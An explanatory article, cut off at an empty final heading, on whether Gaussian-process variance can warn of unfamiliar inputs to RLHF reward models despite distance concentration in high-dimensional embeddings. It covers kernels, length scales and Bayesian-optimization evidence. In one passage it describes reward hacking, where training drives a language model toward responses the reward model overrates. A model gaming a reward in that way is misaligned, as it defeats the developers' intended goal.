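# Does distance concentration defeat Gaussian-process uncertainty as a warning of unfamiliar inputs to reward models?

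## How a Gaussian process measures uncertainty about a reward

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's response to a prompt, or compares two responses, according to what people would prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model returns a score for any text, including text unlike anything its human raters judged, and the score alone doesn't show how well the data support it.

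A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance, which is normally small near the training data and larger far away. Added to a reward model, it could flag scores that may be unreliable. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, lists several uses for these flags: developers can lower the reward of uncertain responses, drop them from training, or send them to people for labeling. These uses depend on the variance being higher on unfamiliar inputs. The usual formulas compute the variance from distances between vectors thousands of numbers long, and in that many dimensions distances tend to become nearly equal.

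### Reward models and unfamiliar inputs

Training starts from comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, ties the choice to the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log P over the dataset, which makes the raters' choices as probable as possible.

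The network usually turns the prompt and response into an embedding x, a vector of hidden activations, and a linear head takes its dot product with a weight vector u to give the score r = u·x. If the embeddings stay fixed, the training loss constrains u only along the directions in which the preferred and rejected embeddings differed. A new response whose embedding differs along some other direction gets a score that no rater's choice has tested.

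Reward models do become less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained linear-head reward models from six language models on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. The models ranked 75.2% of held-out pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to 66.5% when the responses were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and to 62.1% on mathematics and code. Models trained on mathematics had a larger drop, from 97.1% on held-out problems to 50.5% on chat and code, about what random guessing would achieve. Yet the same models scored 98.8% on a different set of mathematics problems, so a new dataset alone did not reduce their accuracy.

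Changes to responses seem to reduce a reward model's accuracy more than changes to prompts do, which is a concern because RLHF changes the responses. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues found this asymmetry in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives figures with the same pattern. Accuracy was 72.3% on familiar data, 70.29% with translated prompts, and 65.69% when some of the words in the responses were replaced with random ones.

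A training run also samples unfamiliar responses unevenly, favoring those that score highly. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats reward hacking (high scores for responses that miss the intended goal) as a form of distribution shift, in which optimization reaches responses where the preference data barely constrain the reward model.

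*Generalization Analogies* (2023) built 69 distribution shifts and found that reward models based on LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, generalized remarkably well across the extreme ones. This was partly because the reward models had a general preference for text that a language model can easily predict. That preference transfers widely, but it doesn't measure whether a response followed its instructions, and the models often failed when the prompt offered "$100" for a wrong answer.

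### Too little data, or too much disagreement

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, and more comparisons reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from disagreement among the raters, which more comparisons can't remove. If half of them prefer one poem and half the other, further comparisons will still split about evenly.

*RewardUQ* uses a standard identity to separate the two. Let Y be the rater's choice, coded 1 or 0, and let θ stand for the reward model's unknown parameters:

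Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ])

The epistemic part is the variance of the predictions across plausible parameters, and the aleatoric part is the average noise that remains once the parameters are known. Suppose two reward functions fit the data equally well. On one pair of responses, the first function gives A a 0.9 probability of being preferred and the second gives it 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is aleatoric. On another pair, both functions give 0.5. The average prediction and total variance are the same as before, but all of the variance is aleatoric because the functions agree.

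Some reward models output a spread as well as a score, but that spread does not necessarily show whether an input is unfamiliar. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for instance, gives each response a normally distributed utility with its own standard deviation, to capture variation in human preferences. A network fits that standard deviation to the same preference data, so there is no particular reason for it to grow on text unlike the data. The Gaussian process variance is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. This difference matters in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), where Xu, Lu and colleagues pass uncertain comparisons to a slower, more capable language model. They argue that a better judge can help where the reward model lacks data, but may not help much where people simply disagree.

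### Kernels and the length scale

A Gaussian process models the unknown reward at each input as a random variable, and any finite set of these variables has a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify the process completely. Modelers usually set the mean to zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the rewards at x and x′.

With t for the distance between two embeddings and ℓ for the length scale, three common kernels are:

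- Gaussian: k = exp(−t² / 2ℓ²)
- Matérn-1/2: k = exp(−t / ℓ)
- Matérn-3/2: k = (1 + √3·t/ℓ) · exp(−√3·t/ℓ)

All three equal 1 at distance zero and fall toward 0 as the distance grows, a property called kernel locality. They imply different degrees of smoothness in the reward. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, point out that using the Gaussian kernel means assuming that the function has infinitely many derivatives and that its values near any single point determine it everywhere. Functions drawn with the Matérn-3/2 kernel have one derivative, and those drawn with Matérn-1/2 are continuous but jagged.

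The length scale ℓ determines how close two inputs must be to count as near. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the standard textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, explain it through how often a random function on a line rises past a given level. By their formula, a function drawn using the Gaussian kernel rises past its mean once every 2πℓ on average, or about every six length scales.

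A wrong length scale ℓ distorts the uncertainty. *Regression*, the textbook's chapter on prediction, shows this with data generated at ℓ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Refitting with ℓ = 0.3 drives the estimated noise almost to zero, because so flexible a function can pass through every point, and the error bars then widen quickly between and beyond the points. Refitting with ℓ = 3 raises the noise estimate to 0.89, because the function varies too slowly to follow the real wiggles, which are then treated as noise. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data averaged over all the functions the process allows, clearly favors ℓ = 1. The poor fits are also visible in a plot when the input is one-dimensional, but nobody can check by eye in an embedding space with thousands of dimensions, and much of the dispute over Gaussian processes on reward models is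 about how to choose ℓ.

### The predictive variance

After n training observations, the variance of the reward at a new input x is

v(x) = k(x,x) − kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ

The prior variance k(x,x) is the uncertainty at x before any data. For the kernels above it is the same at every input, and the examples here set it to 1. The vector kₓ holds the n covariances between x and the training inputs. The matrix K holds the covariances among the training inputs. Inverting it discounts repetition, so two copies of one training input count as a single observation with half the noise variance. The noise variance σ² measures how much the observations scatter around the true reward, and I is the identity matrix.

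The formula subtracts a term that is never negative, so data can lower the variance but cannot raise it above the prior. The observed rewards do not appear in the formula; as *Regression* notes, the variance depends only on where the inputs lie. A reward model could therefore be badly wrong about a familiar kind of response while v(x) stayed low.

If there is only one training point, and its correlation with x is ρ, then v = 1 − ρ²/(1 + σ²). The table shows how v changes as x moves away from that point.

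| Distance from the training point | Gaussian correlation ρ | Variance, σ² = 0 | Variance, σ² = 0.1 | Matérn-1/2 correlation ρ | Variance, σ² = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.091 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 ℓ | 0.882 | 0.221 | 0.292 | 0.607 | 0.632 |
| 1 ℓ | 0.607 | 0.632 | 0.666 | 0.368 | 0.865 |
| 2 ℓ | 0.135 | 0.982 | 0.983 | 0.135 | 0.982 |
| 3 ℓ | 0.011 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.050 | 0.998 |

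Two length scales from a single training point, the variance has almost returned to its prior value. The correlation at that distance is 0.135, but the reduction in variance is proportional to the correlation squared, so the point removes less than 2% of the variance. Many weak correlations can still add up, so with thousands of training points the variance may fall well below the level any one of them would produce alone.

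Preference data complicate the formula because raters supply choices rather than numbers. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, handle class labels with Laplace's approximation, which replaces the exact distribution with a Gaussian centered on its peak. In effect, the noise σ² for each comparison becomes 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of the choice, and this is always at least 4. One comparison therefore lowers a prior variance of 1 to 0.8 at best, even at the input where the rater made it. The labels now affect the variance slightly, through p. One method in *RewardUQ* omits the p(1 − p) weights to save computation, so its variance again depends only on the embeddings.

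There is also a question of what the variance is a variance *of*. Adding the same constant to every response's score for one prompt changes no Bradley-Terry probability, so comparisons can never settle that constant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty of a single score is ill-defined, and they model the difference between two responses directly. A Gaussian process over single scores does still return a finite variance, thanks to its prior, but some of it belongs to a constant that no amount of data will pin down. Taking the variance of a difference removes the problem:

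Var(r(A) − r(B)) = v(A) + v(B) − 2c(A,B)

where c(A,B) is the covariance that remains between the two scores after training. For a model of pairs, "input" in what follows means the embedding of a pair.

Not every Gaussian process uses distance. A Bayesian linear head puts a Gaussian distribution over the weights u, which is equivalent to a Gaussian process whose kernel is a constant times x·x′. This kernel has no length scale, and the variance it gives grows with the norm of the embedding. The worry about distances applies directly to the Gaussian and Matérn kernels, and to SNGP, the approximate Gaussian-process layer that Xu and colleagues use.

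### Distance concentration

Draw two points at random, each with d coordinates from a standard normal distribution. In each coordinate the difference between them has variance 2, so the squared difference has mean 2 and variance 8. Adding up d independent coordinates gives a squared distance with mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). The spread relative to the mean is

√(8d) / 2d = √(2/d)

That is 100% at d = 2, 14% at d = 100 and 2.2% at d = 4,096, a common embedding length for language models of around eight billion parameters. This shrinking of differences relative to the mean is called distance concentration. In absolute terms, the standard deviation of ordinary, unsquared distances stays close to 1 in high dimensions, while their mean grows like √(2d), reaching about 90.5 at d = 4,096.

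Even a large dataset barely helps. *RewardUQ* trains on a version of UltraFeedback with about 62,000 comparisons. If we draw that many standard normal points in 4,096 dimensions, the nearest neighbor of a new point from the same distribution is typically about 87 away, hardly closer than the average point.

Distances also concentrate when points are spread uniformly over a unit cube. Binois and Wycoff (2022), in *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization*, give a mean squared distance of d/6 for this case. The same arithmetic as before gives the squared distance a relative spread of √(1.4/d), or 1.8% at d = 4,096. They warn that this makes a covariance based on distance harder to learn from. General theorems extend the effect to many other distributions. However, the calculation assumes that the coordinates are independent, and a neural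 network's activations may not be.

### Three ways the variance could fail

"The variance stops working" can mean at least three things, and arguments about distance concentration often slide from one to another.

The posterior variance at an input may equal the prior variance. This is correct when the input is unfamiliar, because the training data provide no information about its reward, but it is a failure when familiar inputs also have the prior variance.

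The variance may be the same everywhere, at whatever level. Imagine perfect concentration, with every pair of inputs, old or new, equally far apart and so equally correlated at ρ. The formula then gives every new input the variance

v = 1 − nρ² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ + σ²)

With 1,000 training points, σ² = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the posterior variance is 0.99, almost the same as the prior variance. With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.50. Only the first value suggests high uncertainty, but neither helps distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, because equal distances give every new input the same variance. The length scale determines how high that variance is.

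The variance may also fail to rank new inputs above familiar ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of new inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged as the flagging threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen new input has higher variance than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means familiar inputs tend to have the higher variance. AUROC depends only on the order of the variances, so doubling them all or squeezing them into a narrow band without changing their order leaves it unchanged.

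These made-up variances, with a prior of 1, show how far the three meanings can come apart.

| Pattern | Familiar inputs | New inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Close to the prior everywhere, order intact | 0.9990, 0.9991, 0.9992 | 0.9996, 0.9997, 0.9998 | 1.00 |
| Identical everywhere, far below the prior | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
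| Varied, in the wrong order | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.33 |

When the variances are all close to the prior, a developer can still detect novel inputs perfectly by flagging every variance above 0.9994. But subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each reward achieves almost nothing, because every response loses practically the same amount. So a high AUROC shows that the variance separates novel inputs from familiar ones, but whether a given use can benefit depends on how large the differences in variance are. AUROC for novelty also doesn't measure whether the novel inputs are the ones the reward model gets wrong.

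There are three competing views of what happens to the variance in practice. The first is that it returns to its prior value everywhere, because in high dimensions even familiar inputs lie too far from the training data for the kernel to connect them. The second is that the variance stays informative as long as the length scale grows with the typical distance, because the small remaining differences between distances can still separate new inputs from old ones. The third, opposite to the first, is that the variance is too small everywhere, even in regions with no data.

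## The case that the variance returns to its prior everywhere

The first view assumes a modest length scale, such as a software library's default. In high dimensions, even a familiar input is then many length scales from its closest training point. Fitting the length scale to the data may not help, because the fitting procedure can get stuck at its initial value.

### The nearest-neighbor theorem

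The mathematical core of the argument comes from research on database search. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, asked when the closest point in a dataset is much closer than the rest. For each dimension d, draw n independent data points from one distribution, and draw a query point independently of them, possibly from another distribution. Both distributions may change with d, but n stays fixed. Let D be the distance from the query to a data point. If, for some constant p > 0,

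Var(Dᵖ) / (E[Dᵖ])² → 0 as d → ∞,

then for every ε > 0

P(D_max ≤ (1 + ε) · D_min) → 1.

So in a high enough dimension, the farthest data point is almost certainly no more than 1% farther away than the nearest. The same holds for 0.1% or any other positive margin. This follows because, under the condition, Dᵖ divided by its mean converges to 1 for each data point. Since the number of points is fixed, the smallest and largest of these ratios also converge to 1, and so does the largest divided by the smallest.

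The theorem doesn't require independent coordinates. Beyer and colleagues built a dataset that meets the theorem's condition even though every coordinate correlates with every other and each new one varies more than the last. In simulations with a million points, it behaved almost exactly like independent uniform data. For the uniform data, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension. That ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller in 10 dimensions and only 4 in 20 dimensions.

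However, the theorem gives a limit but no rate of convergence. Another of the paper's examples has independent normal coordinates with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It meets the condition, but the spread of its squared distances relative to their mean shrinks only like 1/log d. At d = 4,096 this relative spread is 20%, compared with 2.2% when all the coordinates have equal variance.

Durrant and Kabán later proved the converse in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, that for a large enough sample, the nearest and farthest distances converge *only* if the relative variance goes to zero. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) combines the two theorems into a single necessary and sufficient condition. *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search* (2009) describes an intermediate case in which the probability that the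 distance ratio falls below 1 + ε stays strictly below one in the limit.

The converse theorem matters because distances in realistic data may not concentrate at all. Durrant and Kabán study data in which hidden factors drive the coordinates and each coordinate adds its own noise. In the simplest version, every coordinate equals one shared standard normal factor plus independent noise of variance 1. Their formula shows that the relative variance of the squared distances approaches 0.5 as coordinates are added, so their standard deviation approaches 71% of their mean. Adding hidden factors without limit doesn't necessarily restore concentration, but it does if the factors are independent with mean zero and act along orthogonal directions, because the coordinates are then too weakly correlated to prevent it. They conclude that concentration depends on how rich the correlations between coordinates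 are, and that high dimension alone doesn't produce it.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that concentration is intrinsic to high-dimensional geometry and doesn't depend on statistical assumptions. It compares Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data and finds the same decay in all four once the data are standardized. The claim goes too far, because those four cases vary the tails and sparsity of the data, whereas the counterexamples of Durrant and Kabán depend on strong correlations between coordinates.

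### From equal distances to equal variances

A theorem about distances becomes a statement about uncertainty only through the kernel. Suppose every pair of training inputs has correlation ρ, and a test input has correlation ρ\* with each of them. Writing J for the n × n matrix of ones, the matrix in the variance formula is

K + σ²I = (1 − ρ + σ²)I + ρJ

Multiplying a vector of ones by this matrix returns the same vector scaled by 1 − ρ + σ² + nρ, so multiplying by the inverse divides by that number. The vector kₓ is just ρ\* times a vector of ones. The predictive variance is therefore

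v = 1 − nρ\*² / (1 − ρ + σ² + nρ)

A familiar input is as far from the training points as they are from each other, so ρ\* = ρ, which gives the earlier formula for perfect concentration. As n grows, v then falls toward a limit of 1 − ρ. The table uses σ² = 0.1, and its last finite n is roughly the size of the preference dataset in *RewardUQ*.

| Correlation ρ = ρ\* | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 62,000 | Limit |
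|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.554 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.9992 | 0.9910 | 0.9900 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99999 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 0.999 |

More data barely help when all inputs are equally correlated, because each reward then behaves like the sum of a component shared by all inputs, with variance ρ, and a component of its own, with variance 1 − ρ. Training data can determine the shared component but contain no information about a new input's own component. Many weak correlations can add up in general, but here they can never reduce the variance by more than ρ.

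With a fixed, short length scale, ρ itself falls almost to zero. For standard normal coordinates and the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1, two points at the typical distance of √(2d) have correlation e⁻ᵈ. This is 0.00005 at d = 10 and about 10⁻¹⁷⁷⁹ at d = 4,096, which a computer stores as zero. Even the nearest of 62,000 training points is then about 87 length scales away, compared with the typical 90.5, so its correlation is also stored as zero. The Matérn-1/2 kernel falls off far more slowly but still gives a correlation of only about 10⁻³⁹ at the typical distance.

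Rounding makes this near failure complete. In double precision, a variance within about 10⁻¹⁶ of 1 is rounded to exactly 1. With the Gaussian kernel, a lone training point therefore has no effect on the computed variance at inputs more than about six length scales away. In single precision, which is common in deep learning, the limit is about four. When every input gets exactly the prior variance, the AUROC is 0.5.

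The theorem alone doesn't imply this result, because it compares one query's distances to different data points, not one query's distances with another's. Suppose the training inputs have standard normal coordinates in 4,096 dimensions, and some new inputs come from a wider distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each coordinate. A familiar input is about 90.5 from nearly every training point, and a new one is about 115. Distances have concentrated in both cases, but the two inputs are still easy to tell apart. In the formula, ρ\* is smaller for the new input, and the variances match only because both correlations round to zero at a length scale of 1.

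A result on a local Gaussian process, which predicts from an input's nearest training points alone, makes the same distinction. Stephenson, Allison and Pyzer-Knapp (2024), in *Further Understanding of a Local Gaussian Process Approximation*, consider normal inputs whose coordinates each have variance 1/d, which has the same effect as multiplying the length scale by √d. For kernels that satisfy 1 − k ≤ L(t/ℓ)² for some constant L, they show that the probability of an off-diagonal entry of K differing from its mean by ε or more is at most

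8L² / (ε² d ℓ⁴)

This goes to zero as d grows, so the entries approach a constant. Stephenson and colleagues point out that the constant need not be zero. With the Gaussian kernel and ℓ = 1, it is about e⁻¹, or 0.37, and at d = 4,096 entries typically differ from it by less than 0.01. Putting ρ = 0.37 into the equal-correlation formula gives a variance of 0.63 for large n. The variance is nearly the same at every input from that distribution, but more than a third below the prior.

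So concentration makes the correlations equal, and a short length scale makes them zero. The first view needs the short length scale.

### A kernel matrix close to the identity

The best-documented cases come from Bayesian optimization, which searches for the maximum of a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate, using a Gaussian process to choose each next point. Researchers in the field long believed that the method fails beyond about 20 dimensions.

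Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, show how a short length scale could produce that failure. They spread points evenly over a unit cube, apply the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 0.5, and compute how much the observations could reveal about the function:

information gain = ½ log det(I + K/σ²)

If the points are uncorrelated, K is the identity matrix and each new point adds the same amount of information, so total information rises in a straight line. In 18 dimensions, the curve visibly departs from this line only after about 3,000 points. In 24 dimensions, 5,000 points are not enough to separate the curve from the line. Hvarfner and colleagues conclude that K is close to the identity and that the model quickly returns to its prior mean and variance away from the data.

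The size of the correlations explains this. The mean squared distance between two random points in a unit cube is d/6, which is 4 at d = 24. Two points that far apart have a correlation of e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. At d = 18 the correlation is e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025, which is small but noticeable when thousands of points contribute.

The correlations are near zero because almost all the distances are long compared with ℓ, and distance concentration has little to do with it. In 24 dimensions the squared distances still have a relative spread of about 24%, so some pairs of points are much closer than others. The ratio of distance to length scale also depends partly on the modeler, which weakens the link between the first view and concentration. The equal-correlation formula is only a rough guide at this dimension, because a few unusually close pairs can matter. Even where two curves coincide on a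 plot, there may be small, informative differences in variance.

*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) shows that a return to the prior can stall Bayesian optimization, which picks its next point by climbing a surface computed from the predicted mean and variance. That surface is flat where both have returned to the prior. With 20 random observations and a short enough length scale, a standard optimizer started from random points did not move, because the computed slope was numerically zero.

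### Why fitting the length scale may not help

Practitioners usually fit the length scale by starting from some value and adjusting it step by step to raise the marginal likelihood. This fails when the starting value is so short that the kernel matrix equals the identity, because the likelihood then has no slope to follow. If ℓ = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.2 both make every correlation zero, for example, they give exactly the same likelihood. The procedure then stays at its starting value, even if a much longer length scale would fit far better.

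The same flat region creates a second ambiguity if the prior variance is a free parameter s² instead of 1. The matrix in the likelihood becomes (s² + σ²)I, so the data determine only the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance. The split between uncertainty about the reward and noise depends on starting values or other assumptions, so even the level of the flat variance may be arbitrary.

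Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, unrelated to the earlier paper on language-model judges, work out when the slope disappears. They write the Gaussian kernel as exp(−u²), where u = t/ℓ, so their ℓ = 0.5 corresponds to about 0.35 in the notation used here. Each pair of training points contributes to the slope through its entry in the derivative of K, which is at most a constant times

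u² · exp(−u²) / ℓ

The factor u²exp(−u²) falls below 2⁻⁵³, the rounding limit of double precision, once u exceeds 6.58. For two points drawn uniformly from a unit cube, and any threshold τ with d > 6ℓ²τ², they prove that

P(u ≥ τ) > 1 − 2 exp(−(d − 6ℓ²τ²)² / 18d)

With ℓ = 0.5 and τ = 6.58, this probability exceeds 99% once d reaches 205. The Matérn-5/2 kernel is smoother than the Matérn kernels described earlier but decays about as slowly. Its threshold is 21.98, so the same guarantee holds from d = 1,040.

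The bound covers one pair of points, and a fit uses all the pairs. Xu and colleagues say that extending it to every pair at once gives a result too loose to match what happens in practice, so they also ran experiments. They trained Gaussian processes on 500 uniform points in 50 to 600 dimensions, using two test functions. One depends on all the coordinates and the other on only six. Both gave the same thresholds:

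| Starting length scale | Gaussian kernel fails from | Matérn-5/2 kernel fails from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
| 0.5 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.693 | 200 | 600 |
| 1.0 | 400 | no failure up to 600 |

The starting length scale of 0.693, or ln 2, is the default in GPyTorch, a widely used Gaussian process library. When training failed, the length scales barely changed, and the mean squared error on test points was around 1.0, compared with less than 0.2 in successful runs with the Gaussian kernel. With a starting length scale of 0.5, the Matérn-5/2 kernel failed at 400 dimensions, well below the 1,040 given by the bound, so training can stall while the slope is still above the rounding limit.

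Papenmeier and colleagues test a more extreme case. They draw a random function in 1,000 dimensions from a Gaussian process with a Matérn-5/2 kernel and length scale ℓ = 0.5, observe it at 1 or 10 random points, and fit the length scale by maximum likelihood, starting from ln 2. After 500 steps, the estimate is still ln 2. When they add a prior that favors long length scales, the estimate moves, and with ten observations it settles between the value the prior favors and the true one.

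This experiment is weaker evidence for the first view than it may seem. With one observation, the likelihood doesn't depend on the length scale in any dimension, so the data give no information about it. With ten, the typical distance between points is about 26 true length scales, which makes the true correlations around 10⁻²². The function values really are unrelated, and a variance equal to the prior is correct almost everywhere. The experiment does show that a fitted length scale can stay at its starting value even when the data don't support that value.

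Their tests on practical problems are stronger evidence. When the fit started from a length scale of ln 2, the slope vanished on two simulated robot-control tasks with 888 and 6,392 dimensions, and the search did no better than choosing points at random. The slope did not vanish on a vehicle-design task with 124 dimensions or a DNA-based task with 180, where the fitted length scales were similar to those from other methods. Language-model embeddings usually have thousands of dimensions, closer to the robot tasks. If 4,096 standard normal coordinates were a fair model of an embedding, a fit started at ln 2 would begin with points about 130 length scales apart.

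Still, a stalled optimizer is a numerical problem and is weak evidence of which length scale the data favor. A developer can detect the stall because the length scale stays where it started and the Gaussian process's predictions on held-out data fall back to a constant. Xu and colleagues avoid it by using an initial length scale that grows with the dimension, and the second view depends on this remedy.

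### What these results assume about the data

Almost all of these calculations use points whose coordinates vary independently and fill the space evenly. Beyer and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that nearest neighbors are never meaningful in high dimensions. When they generated each point's 100 coordinates from two random numbers, the distances behaved like those of two-dimensional data. Clusters also help, because a query inside a tight cluster is much closer to that cluster's points than to any others, while a query outside every cluster has no such close neighbors. If familiar responses fall in clusters and unfamiliar ones fall between them, the distances differ enough for a Gaussian process to tell them apart.

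Their one detailed result on real data showed weaker distance concentration than the simulations. In color histograms of about 13,500 images, reduced to 64 dimensions, at least half the dataset lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbor for only 15% of queries. In the 20-dimensional uniform simulation, the *farthest* of a million points was only four times as far away as the nearest. The success of search over neural embeddings also suggests that distances concentrate less in real data. Lakshman and colleagues start from the puzzle that databases routinely find useful neighbors among high-dimensional embeddings, although classical theory predicts that they should struggle.

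The first view's prediction also depends on the scale of the inputs. In a unit cube, or with standardized coordinates, distances grow like √d. But many systems rescale each embedding to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. Two perpendicular embeddings are then √2 apart, or about two length scales at the GPyTorch default, and their correlation under the Gaussian kernel is about 0.12. The prediction then fails, even though the embeddings may have thousands of coordinates and be nearly equal distances apart.

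Relaxing the theorem's assumption of a fixed number of data points does less to avoid its conclusion. Close neighbors reappear if the dataset grows exponentially with the dimension, but no preference dataset could grow that large when the data vary in thousands of independent directions.

Finally, the experiments come from regression and optimization, and none involves a reward model. Their inputs are mostly points in a cube instead of text embeddings, and their observations are numbers instead of choices. Xu and colleagues' fitting experiments also draw training and test points from the same uniform distribution, so they can show a Gaussian process assigning high variance to familiar inputs, but they contain no unfamiliar inputs on which to measure an AUROC.

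## The case that the variance survives with a suitable length scale

The second view is that the variance fails as a warning because the length scale is too short for the dimension, and that lengthening ℓ as the dimension grows fixes this.

### Scaling with the square root of the dimension

The Gaussian and Matérn kernels depend on distance only through the ratio t/ℓ. The typical distance is √(d/6) between points in a unit cube and √(2d) between standard normal points, so in both cases setting ℓ = c√d makes d cancel. In the cube, the Gaussian kernel gives two points at the typical distance a correlation of

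exp(−(d/6) / (2c²d)) = exp(−1 / (12c²))

whatever the dimension.

Hvarfner and colleagues build this scaling into a prior distribution over length scales, which the fit combines with the marginal likelihood. The logarithm of ℓ is normally distributed with mean √2 + ½ ln d and standard deviation √3. The distribution of ℓ peaks at about 0.2√d, which is 0.5 for six dimensions and 13 for 4,096. At the peak, the typical correlation in a unit cube is about 0.14 in any dimension, whereas a fixed ℓ of 0.5 gives 0.0003 at d = 24. The prior keeps a fit from stalling at a short starting value, but one standard deviation is a factor of 5.7 in ℓ, which is wide enough for the data to outweigh the prior. *BO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for Bayesian optimization, calls a prior of this kind arguably the simplest solution so far to the problem of high dimensions.

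The √d rule matches the length scale ℓ to the typical distance between points. *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) studies searches confined to a small box and concludes that ℓ should grow with the side of the box times √d. A length scale that ignores either factor makes the points nearly independent or the function too smooth.

The same caution applies to embeddings. Suppose a developer uses a length scale of 13, the peak of Hvarfner and colleagues' prior for 4,096 dimensions. That prior assumes inputs in a unit cube. If the embedding coordinates are standard normal instead, typical distances are 3.5 times as long as in the cube, and the typical correlation is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. If the system rescales every embedding to length 1, two perpendicular embeddings have a correlation of 0.994. The same length scale therefore fails in opposite ways depending on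 how the embeddings are scaled.

The length scale ℓ can also grow too fast. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that if length scales grow faster than √d, all the rescaled distances shrink to zero and the model can represent only constant functions.

### What the optimization benchmarks show

Hvarfner and colleagues tested the scaled prior on five practical tasks with 124 to 6,392 dimensions, against methods designed for high dimensions. Ordinary Bayesian optimization with the scaled prior won by a wide margin on the 180-dimensional DNA task and the 6,392-dimensional robot task, and ranked in the top two on the others. It also did well on artificial functions that depend on only four or six of their coordinates, although a method that assumes such sparsity usually did better on these.

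Papenmeier and colleagues then showed that the prior isn't essential. They fitted length scales by maximum likelihood alone, starting at √d/10 instead of ln 2. In a unit cube, this starting value gives the Matérn-5/2 kernel a typical correlation of about 0.004, which is small but leaves the likelihood with a usable slope. One version also generated some candidate points by changing about 20 coordinates of the best points found so far. The table shows how four of the five methods compared ranked by final result, with 1 the best.

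| Task | Maximum likelihood from ln 2 | From √d/10 | From √d/10, with local candidates | Scaled prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle design, 124 dimensions | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| DNA, 180 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Robot control, 888 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Robot control, 6,392 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The old starting value came last on the two robot tasks, where its slope had vanished, which fits the claim that this starting value caused the failure there.

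These results are good evidence that a standard Gaussian process can learn something useful in thousands of dimensions, but much weaker evidence about its variance. The benchmarks score the best point found, and a search can find good points even when its uncertainty estimates are poor. Papenmeier and colleagues attribute success at around 1,000 dimensions to searching near the best points already found, rather than to a well-fitted model. They also found that two of the popular tasks are easier than they look. Only about 31 of the 124 vehicle-design coordinates and 69 of the 180 DNA coordinates had much influence, and in the best solutions the others were mostly at the edge of their range.

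Doumont and colleagues give another reason for doubt by replacing the Gaussian process's usual kernel with a linear one. The plain linear kernel did very badly because its variance grows away from the origin, which draws the search to the boundary. After they mapped the inputs onto a sphere, it matched the best methods on tasks with 60 to more than 6,000 dimensions. If a model without kernel locality does as well, good benchmark results can't show that locality has survived.

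A longer length scale doesn't suit every function either. Papenmeier and colleagues note that if the function varies quickly, the model needs a short ℓ and can't represent the function globally.

### An example in 4,096 dimensions

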